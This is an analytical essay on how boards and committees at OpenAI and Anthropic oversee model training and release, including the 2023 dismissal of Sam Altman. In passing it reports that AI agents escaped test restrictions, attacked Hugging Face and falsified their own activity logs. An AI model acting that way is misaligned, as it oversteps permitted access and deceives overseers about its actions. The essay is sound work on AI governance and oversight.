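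Such a panel could decide how much risk a company may impose on strangers, a moral question on which an astrophysicist has no special authority. It could also question proposed trustees in public and reject those it did not trust. Its members would not need to read technical reports, and they would have little reason to please the company because they would serve only once. The company would have to make the panel's decisions binding, though, or it could ignore them and appoint its first choice.

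## What boards can decide about developing and releasing models

Directors can only influence decisions that reach them. Delaware law lets a board make almost any decision about a model, but boards delegate most of this power. At frontier AI developers, the officers normally decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. The companies differ in which decisions their directors have kept for themselves and how early the directors hear about a model.

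### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules for severe risks are in its Preparedness Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote much of it, and Stokel-Walker explains who makes the final decision. A model normally goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and write a Capabilities Report.
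2. Staff describe the protections they plan in a Safeguards Report.
3. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, judges how much risk would remain and recommends what to do.
4. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and require a different one.

The advisory group cannot block a release, and management may decide without consulting it. The framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model at the High level of danger, and also during development if the model is at the Critical level. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, but according to Stokel-Walker's account from November, the chief executive still makes the final decision.

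Under the California memorandum, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI had already announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release, but the memorandum made that policy a promise to a state official, who can go to court to enforce it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the board may "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

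When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, it named Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman as members. Paul Christiano joined in 2026, so the committee has five members if nobody has left. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need at least one of those three to vote with them to halt a release.

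The committee has a strong right to require reports and information from management, but its members have to know what to ask for. *OpenAI Report Card* says the memorandum also requires the Foundation to give the committee adequate staff and resources, but doubts that the Foundation has done so. It repeats a warning from Not For Private Gain about relying on a handful of part-time directors, and cites as further evidence that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years. Those teams worked for the company, not the committee, so their closure doesn't prove a breach. But it could weaken the committee, which depends on company staff to write the reports it reads.

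### Whether the committee can stop training or internal use

The committee's clearest power is over releases, but a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. If training a model takes four months and staff then use it for three months to write code and run experiments before its release, a committee that reviewed only releases would first vote in the seventh month. By then the model would have had access to the company's systems for three months and might have helped to build its successor.

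*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones, such as which incidents staff treat as minor, can make the release inevitable. The paper calls for companies to record those earlier decisions too, with the name of the person who made each one.

The committee has two good arguments that it can act before a release. First, its power over safety procedures should cover how staff isolate agents during training. It could forbid a training run until the isolation was adequate, which would amount to a pause. Second, the framework's wording about reversing decisions does not mention releases, so it should cover a decision to start a run or give staff access to a model.

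If managers disputed this reading, OpenAI Group's board could order them to stop the work, since it has full legal authority over training and may consider only the mission on safety issues. But Kolter and Christiano have no vote on that board. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating in the committee's mandate that it covers training and internal use, preferably before a dispute arises.

### How Anthropic decides

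Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, employees draft a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans for development or deployment that depend on it can go ahead. They must then promptly send the board and the Trust their decision, the report and the internal feedback.

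Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The Trust receives regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards. None of these rules guarantees that directors see the evidence on a model before customers can use it.

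The previous policy was stronger in this respect. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Trust received a deployment decision and the evidence behind it before Anthropic went ahead. In 2024 the company had gone further, describing its board as ultimately responsible for signing off on new frontier models. Two of that board's four members were executives, so its approval would not have been very independent, but it would at least have come before deployment.

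Directors must approve a Risk Report in advance in one situation, when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This means that Anthropic defends its model partly on the grounds that other developers' models pose similar risks. The Trust must then approve the report too.

Boards have good reason to have a veto over releases that are justified by the availability of competitors' models, because competing companies can all use that argument at once. If three developers have models that would give a terrorist the same help, each can truthfully claim that withholding its own model would change little while the other two remain available. All three then release their models, although they would have been right to wait if they had decided together.

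Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer have considerable influence over whether this veto applies, because they approve the report and the officer interprets the policy. The veto might not apply if a report mentioned competitors but concluded that the comparison had not played a major role. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February version, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based" on marginal risk, which would cover more decisions. The directors could protect their veto by deciding for themselves whether a report needs their approval.

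The Trust gained other powers in April 2026. The trustees can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Trustees who are not AI specialists can therefore get advice from people who are. But the reviewers normally have 30 days to comment, and the policy does not yet require Anthropic to wait for their comments.

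Any change to the policy requires the board's approval, in consultation with the Trust. The board also receives quarterly updates on reports that staff have broken the policy, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. At least one director must be able to receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy's governance section assigns no task to the board's safety and risk committee, so the committee's authority depends on what the full board has delegated to it.

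Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. This fits the policy, under which executives normally decide and then inform the directors. Amodei can release a model without asking the board, but the board can still use its general authority under Delaware law to stop him if it learns of the release in time.

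### How the companies' published rules compare

Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas, including governance. Each score runs from 0%, for a subject the framework does not mention, to 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

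The governance criteria cover who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the process, how the board oversees it, whether staff can speak up and what the company tells the public. One researcher made the initial governance assessment, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

| Developer | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
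| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 0% | 10% |

OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety and Security Committee. Naver, a South Korean internet company, received the same score because its board or risk committee makes the final decision. Naver's rule is arguably stronger, since its managers need approval before they proceed, while OpenAI's managers can proceed unless directors intervene.

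Anthropic's scores are for the policy it replaced in February 2026. The company lost points for having no board committee responsible for risk, but has since created one. It scored 75% for an outside oversight body because of the Trust, which was then entitled to see deployment decisions in advance.

Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Alphabet's directors, a committee of Google executives or DeepMind's own leaders would make decisions about a dangerous model.

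Meta's framework is much clearer about how its managers decide. It names a leadership team and commits the company to stop development if it cannot reduce a catastrophic risk enough. But the commitment applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm, so Meta could be free to continue once a competitor had released something equally dangerous. Anthropic requires its directors to approve a decision that relies heavily on this kind of reasoning.

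xAI hedges heavily on when it would stop. Its framework allows that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is material and unjustifiable, which leaves both the judgement and the response to the company. Between February and August 2025 it also replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Directors at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet could still intervene under their general authority, but they would have no published procedure to rely on.

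These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had promised. Companies also get credit for having a process, whether or not it works well. OpenAI had the joint highest score for board oversight, and its agents still escaped from a test in July 2026. The scores are most useful for showing what companies could easily copy from one another. A company that adopted the best existing governance rule on every criterion would score 75%, while the median score was 20%.

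### Who decided to stop in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work in 2026, which gives some idea of how these procedures work under pressure. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 1 September it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

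OpenAI announced the broader pause of training and testing later that month, after another agent got past its internet restrictions. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters report on the Wall Street Journal's findings. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

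The table shows who would normally make each decision under the companies' own rules, and what directors could have done about it.

| Decision | Who normally decides | What directors could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Management | The committee could require safer procedures; OpenAI Group's board could order a stop |
| Astra's Critical designation | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board could reverse it |
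| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Altman or someone he designates | The committee could halt the release itself |
| Anthropic's pause of training environments | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board could order or extend a pause |

Managers probably made all of these decisions, because directors would have had to step outside the normal process to make them. This is only an inference from the rules. An announcement that "OpenAI" has paused training is equally consistent with a choice by Altman, an order from Kolter's committee, or an attempt by Altman to preempt such an order. Minutes or testimony would settle the question, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI might produce some.

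Even if directors approved all of these stops, we would still know little about their power over an unwilling chief executive, because Altman had strong reasons of his own to pause after July, including investigations, bad publicity and the danger of another escape. The harder case is a committee ordering managers to hold back a model that they want to release and investors expect.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. They would rather a company admit that it has never stopped anything than describe its process. They also think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of complete stops, because a good challenge often makes a stop unnecessary. OpenAI could publish both numbers for its Safety and Security Committee without revealing anything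 about its models. It could also hold a drill in which the committee orders staff to halt a training run and an observer times how long they take.

Anthropic made explicit in April that it can pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it promises to do so in far fewer cases. For example, if it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A director could then still argue for waiting, but could no longer cite the promise. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the company will not slow down on its own and that most of its proposals for pacing AI depend on the rest of the industry.

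### Which powers directors can use

The easiest power for directors to use is the power to get information, and all their other powers depend on it. They can ask for test results without accusing anybody or costing the company much money. OpenAI's committee can demand reports from management. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, so directors can question many people besides the two who approved it. But officers still choose most of what goes into the reports, so independent staff would help a lot.

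A short delay is the next easiest decision. Suppose a new model would add a tenth to Anthropic's revenue, which thezvi puts at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Holding the model back for two weeks would cost about $260 million in sales, a modest price if the extra tests might reveal a serious danger. Directors can ask for those tests without deciding that the model should never come out, and a delay is easy to reverse. Delays are much harder to get once the company has announced a release date, so directors need to know the planned schedule.

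OpenAI's committee has the clearest veto on releases, although Kolter and Christiano cannot use it alone. Anthropic's board and Trust each have a veto when marginal risk matters enough, and in other cases the board can rely on its general authority. I think directors would seldom veto a decision by a united management team, because they would have to be confident that the people who built the model had misjudged it. A veto is still worth having, because managers may fix a problem sooner if they know the directors could refuse.

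Boards can influence development much earlier through budgets. A board can reserve computing power for safety tests, or refuse a contract that only makes sense if the company trains ever larger models. This works best before the company signs computing agreements, because a director who wants to slow down afterward has to justify paying for chips the company isn't using. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026.

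Every board can dismiss its chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's trustees could do so only through the directors they elect. Dismissal is badly suited to a disagreement about one model, because the company loses its chief executive and still has the model. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days.

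## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. governed both the nonprofit and the commercial company it controlled. Investors and employees could not vote for directors. The board could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority, without anyone else's permission. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, counted choosing and assessing the chief executive among a nonprofit board's most important jobs.

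The board had six members. Three were executives: Sam Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) noted in its announcement of the dismissal that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

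### How four directors reached a majority

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", in the words of his October 2025 testimony, which *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces in part. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not filled their seats. Their departures reduced the board from nine members to six, and the votes needed to remove Altman from five to four. Sutskever and the three independent directors together had those four votes.

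The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

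The four directors signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Altman found out the next day. In *OpenAI #10*, Zvi quotes Altman's recollection of getting "fired by surprise on a video call", after which the board immediately published its announcement.

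In its announcement, the board accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and said this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company. Brockman resigned that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

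### From dismissal to return

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 16 November 2023 | Four directors sign the document dismissing Altman |
| Friday 17 November | The board tells Altman and publishes its announcement; Brockman resigns |
| Saturday 18 or Sunday 19 November | Directors briefly discuss a merger with Anthropic's leaders |
| Sunday 19 November | The board publicly stands by its decision and replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch |
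| Monday 20 November | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues; employees threaten to follow them |
| Tuesday 21 November | The board agrees to rehire Altman |
| Wednesday 29 November | Altman formally returns, with a new three-person board |
| 8 December | The new board hires the law firm WilmerHale to review the events |
| 8 March 2024 | OpenAI announces the end of the review, and Altman rejoins the board |

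More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed the letter to the board. They threatened to join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Murati's name came first, although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever also signed, and said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

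Many of the signatories also had money at stake. According to press reports that autumn, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt.

The directors won some concessions. Altman returned without a board seat, and the new board promised an independent review, according to messages that Altman and Taylor sent to staff. Bret Taylor became chair and Larry Summers joined the board. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat.

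### What each side says about the reasons

Toner testified in 2026 that no single act had caused the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune). She learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors were not confident they had enough information to make decisions, and that they expected the stakes to rise as the technology advanced (Courthouse News).

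Murati's recorded testimony supports part of this. She said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But Field reports that she also called her concerns "completely management related".

Altman attributed the dispute to "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He also criticised how the directors had removed him. In an April 2026 blog post, he admitted avoiding conflict during the dispute (AI Directory). OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth, he replied that he was sure there had been times when he did not.

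WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024:

- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors led to the dismissal.
- The directors were not acting on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.
- They acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
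- They had broad discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The summary of WilmerHale's review does not settle whether Altman misled the board. The firm found that the public announcement accurately described the directors' reasons for dismissing him, which shows that they were sincere, but they could still have been wrong. It also found that his conduct did not require dismissal. That finding is compatible with some dishonesty, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require it.

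OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should be removed would have undone that deal. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. A commenter on the forum post *An OA update* had heard that the investigators looked only at the dismissal and did not offer witnesses confidentiality. This is hearsay, but if true, the lack of confidentiality would have discouraged employees from criticising their chief executive.

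### What the sworn evidence added

Sutskever's deposition shows that the directors' main document, a memo, rested on little direct knowledge. One section concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. The section contained an accusation that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer at the company, thought of that review. Sutskever heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon about it. He also testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

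In another passage, Sutskever claimed that Altman had lost his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it with that executive. In the memo he suggested people the directors might interview, but he never discussed with them whether anyone had done so. He later concluded that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

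The accusations could still be true despite these gaps. Toner and McCauley had seen Altman's dealings with the board themselves, and Murati confirmed her main complaint under oath. Sutskever had reasons to protect OpenAI. He estimated his stake at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He still confirmed at trial in May 2026 that he had seen a pattern of lying, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

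WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety is accurate but can be taken too far. Nobody has produced evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a particular model, but they did worry about what his conduct would mean for more powerful ones. Sutskever considered his conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, and Murati texted Altman during the crisis that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". If directors rely on officers for safety evidence and cannot believe the chief executive, they have a safety problem even when every current product is harmless.

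Schizer made a similar point about GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer answered that a board could not accept that. His answer depends on the assumption, which Sutskever's testimony does not support.

Musk lost his suit because he had sued too late, so the court never resolved these disputes. Several points remain contested:

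- whether Altman deliberately misled the directors, or they misunderstood each other;
- whether the directors wavered during the weekend, as Altman implied when he texted Murati that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back";
- whether Toner or Anthropic started the merger talks, which Sutskever recalled opposing while the other directors were much more supportive.

Toner's place on the board was also in dispute before the dismissal. In October 2023 she had published an article that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and favourable to Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether to remove her, and at one point supported doing so. A few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman.

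### Why a valid decision failed

The directors gave way because they might soon have governed a company with almost no staff. No court or regulator overruled them. Without Altman and Brockman, the board had four members, so even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three were a majority and could have kept Shear as chief executive.

#### The missing explanation

In its announcement, the board asked employees to believe a serious accusation against Altman without evidence. On Sunday it only restated the accusation, saying that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its supervision. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way", but they had worked with Altman for years, and many had seldom met the people accusing him.

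The directors may have wanted to protect Murati and Sutskever as sources, or to avoid a defamation suit. But they could have given a specific example from their own experience, such as learning about ChatGPT from Twitter, without exposing either source. That would at least have given staff something to judge. They had little else to publish because they had not checked most of the memo's claims.

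#### The power to leave

When a large workforce resigns, its members normally end up at different employers, but Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff together. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so the staff could have carried on with much the same work.

Suppose an engineer expects to make $1 million from the pending share sale. If half her colleagues leave, the sale will probably collapse. If the letter succeeds, she keeps her job and gets the money, and if it fails, she can move to Microsoft. She has good reason to sign even if she thinks the directors are probably right about Altman. The letter therefore shows how badly employees wanted to save the company, but is poor evidence of what they thought of Altman's honesty. Nobody knows how many signed for the money, out of loyalty, or because everyone around them was signing.

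Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board, and the directors had not warned it before dismissing Altman. Field reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, firmly backed Altman. Microsoft could defeat the board because it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs.

The charity's purpose did not require the company to survive. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. That could be true if the alternative were a dangerous company. But the researchers would have built the same technology at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission, and the charity would have lost its influence over the work.

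#### The successor

The board announced that it expected a "seamless transition" to Murati. Within hours she was no longer a reliable successor, and she soon tried to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI then had its third chief executive in three days, and few of its employees knew him.

Murati was best placed to explain the decision to staff because she had supplied much of the evidence for it. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team this, and would serve only if the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." The directors deserve part of the blame, because their plan depended on an executive whose public support they had not secured.

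#### Size and vacancies

The three empty seats made the dismissal possible but less likely to last. With a full board, the directors who wanted the dismissal would have had to persuade at least one more person to vote for it. That might have prevented the dismissal or forced the directors to investigate properly first. Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the directors' inexperience "in board matters", so an additional director with experience of replacing a chief executive would have been especially useful.

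### Whether boards are powerless or this one blundered

If the fault lay with these directors, a proper inquiry, a specific explanation and a willing successor should have been enough to make the dismissal last. Those steps would have made little difference if boards cannot control AI companies, because the staff would still have followed Altman and Microsoft would still have hired them.

Uber is a partial comparison, and it shows that a founder with loyal staff can still lose. Its co-founder Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive in 2017 after large investors demanded it. More than 1,000 of the company's roughly 12,000 employees signed a petition to bring him back, but it failed. Uber's investors were pushing Kalanick out, however, while Microsoft, OpenAI's most important investor, was helping Altman, and no company had offered to hire Uber's whole workforce. The comparison suggests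 that the investors' position matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's directors could have changed Microsoft's mind.

Testimony from people who signed the letter would help distinguish between the two explanations. If most would still have signed after reading the memo and hearing Murati confirm it, the directors' silence did not decide the outcome. Evidence of what Microsoft would have done with a week's notice and access to the documents would be even more useful. The best test would be another dismissal by a well-prepared board at a similar company.

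Altman has kept his job even though much of the evidence against him has since become public. This is weak support for the view that he would have kept it even if the board had explained its decision more fully, because in the meantime employees who distrusted him could leave and those who stayed grew much richer.

The episode shows that the board's legal authority was not enough. The directors probably also needed the support of either Microsoft or a large part of the staff, and Murati was their best chance of winning over the staff. On the present evidence, the directors' mistakes were serious enough that their failure does not show that boards are powerless. The episode is also weaker evidence about smaller interventions, because employees who would resign over the loss of their chief executive might well accept a two-week delay to a model.

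### What OpenAI has repaired since

In March 2024 OpenAI added three directors who had led or advised large organisations, created more board committees, tightened its policy on conflicts of interest and opened an anonymous hotline for staff.

| Weakness in 2023 | What has changed | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small, inexperienced board with empty seats | The Foundation has 11 directors, several with long board experience | Nine of them also sit on the company's board, including Altman |
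| Evidence that came through two executives | Staff have a hotline, and the Safety and Security Committee can demand reports | Officers still write most of what directors read |
| No milder power that directors had established in advance | The committee can halt a release | No public case shows it overruling unwilling managers |
| No explanation that staff could judge | OpenAI has announced no rule on explaining a dismissal | Directors could again make an accusation without evidence |
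| No reliable successor | OpenAI has published no succession plan | Outsiders cannot tell whether one exists |
| Staff and investors who could leave together | Nothing in the new structure prevents this | They have more money at stake |

The larger board is less likely to repeat the 2023 mistakes, but it may be less willing to act. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" and thought the new directors were pressing the company harder to deliver returns.

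OpenAI's valuation has risen from about $86 billion at the time of the planned share sale to $852 billion. Ignoring dilution, an employee who kept $1 million of stock would now have nearly $10 million to lose if a dismissal wrecked the company. The Foundation can still replace every director, and the new directors could replace the chief executive, but they would need people willing to work for whomever they chose.

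## Arguments for and against giving directors authority over the direction of AI development

Whether directors should have authority over AI depends on what they would be deciding. Debates about boards often run four decisions together:

- **Release:** whether customers may use a finished model.
- **Training:** whether a training run may start or continue, and how staff must contain it.
- **Research priorities:** what the company tries to build, for example whether its best people work on automating AI research or on controlling AI.
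- **Overall pace:** how quickly the world's most capable AI improves. A board controls only its own company's contribution.

### Less to gain from hurrying

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their boards around the argument that disinterested directors should be able to overrule managers. Managers at an AI company face pressure from competitors and investors to take more risk than they would otherwise think wise. Directors who own no stock and don't run the business feel much less of this pressure. On this view, they should have the final say on dangerous decisions because they gain the least from them.

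The managers themselves now support the first premise. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. Sam Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right. Rosenbacke and colleagues infer that each company, acting alone and presumably in good faith, moves faster than any of them thinks wise. The leading company might also want a slowdown to preserve its lead, but that wouldn't explain why its competitors agreed.

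Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that removing directors' stake in profit does not give them a stake in safety. They call such directors "agents without principals", because nobody can measure how much they benefit humanity, pay them for it or replace them if they misjudge it. Most critics expect these directors to do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they might also do too much and defeat their own purpose. For example, Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee, and in 2022 Unilever responded by giving the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. At OpenAI, safety-minded researchers eventually left to start companies that could compete with it.

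This arrangement has failed at two of the three companies that have tried it, which should worry an investor but is weaker evidence about whether society should want it. Researchers who leave OpenAI can be just as cautious elsewhere, so their departure may not have made the world less safe. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The paper accepts that society might benefit from such directors at AI companies and takes no position on whether OpenAI should have them.

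### Acting before there is a law

A board can demand unpublished test results and meet the next day. Legislators may take years to pass a statute, and a regulator can demand only what the statute allows. If a new danger first becomes visible inside a company, someone there needs the authority to act on it before the law addresses it. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, goes further and argues that corporate governance already regulates AI. He points out that Musk and Altman fought over the technology's future in terms of charitable purpose and fiduciary duty, and that neither took his case to Congress.

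Directors depend on managers for most of their information, and managers may not understand it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the AI agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The agents had also falsified their own activity logs, so even a director with the right to read every record could have been misled.

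This objection is weaker for releases, because the company has to gather its evidence beforehand and directors can refuse to approve the model until they are satisfied. During training, warning signs emerge bit by bit over weeks, so a board would do better to set a rule in advance than to wait for a report and vote on it. For example, the rule could require a run to stop if there is unexpected traffic and resume only after someone has explained it.

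A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes that courts examine how boards make these decisions, much as they already do when a board sells a company. Under its "social business judgment standard", companies would audit their own compliance and report the results to an independent, expert board committee. The standard would put pressure on directors who never asked about a danger. But if courts review only the process, directors who asked good questions and then released a dangerous model would probably be safe.

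### Amoral drift

A board can dismiss a chief executive or veto a decision, while outside advisers can only warn. A chief executive can easily ignore a warning that nobody can act on, so the power to stop a project should belong to people who can also see the evidence. Directors currently combine that power with access to the evidence better than anyone else does. But in 2023, pressure from OpenAI's staff and Microsoft led to the reversal of the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman, even though the decision was legally valid, and directors who expect a similar revolt may never use their authority.

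The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called a company's gradual loss of its social aims "amoral drift". In their model, stockholders would prefer a company to stay clean, but a bidder who plans to make more money by polluting offers them a high price. Each stockholder has too few shares to affect the result, so she feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who foresee this make the company pollute before a bid arrives, so that no bidder can offer more.

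*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Its argument has three premises:

1. AI companies cannot operate without scarce researchers and the computing power of large technology companies.
2. They pay for much of this with equity, because young companies lack the cash.
3. Researchers and suppliers who hold equity want profit as much as stockholders do, and can cripple the company by leaving.

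A board that is safe from stockholders will still drift towards profit because the company depends on researchers and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. The valuation at which investors bought OpenAI employees' shares rose from $29 billion in 2023 to $80 billion in February 2024, which gave employees a large financial stake to protect.

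The chapter considers two remedies. A company could give staff more shares if it avoids AI accidents, but somebody would have to measure safety, and shares that vest after three years would not deter a researcher from creating a danger that appears after ten. The company could also pay staff with cash raised by selling bonds that cost it more if it abandons its mission, but few investors want such bonds. The chapter concludes that citizens who consider AI a serious threat "should not leave it to private ordering".

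Companies controlled by charitable foundations, which are more common in Europe, suggest that drift is not inevitable. Research cited in the same chapter finds that they are relatively successful commercially, and their managers seem less likely to put profit first when the foundation's directors keep some distance from them. The OpenAI Foundation's directors have much less distance, since nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board. Fried and Reiter add that the missions of the foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk and the trust behind Hershey fit well with what investors want, so these companies never face a conflict as severe as OpenAI's.

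Anthropic's share structure blocks the takeover that Hart and Zingales feared, but the company still depends on staff who own stock and on suppliers of computing power, and it faces pressure from competitors. Sarah Kreps of Cornell wondered in ABC News whether American developers would reconsider their guardrails as they compete with Chinese models that will probably tell users whatever they want. A board could miss a gradual loosening of guardrails if it compared each model only with the previous one, so it should also compare what the company releases today with what it refused to release two years ago.

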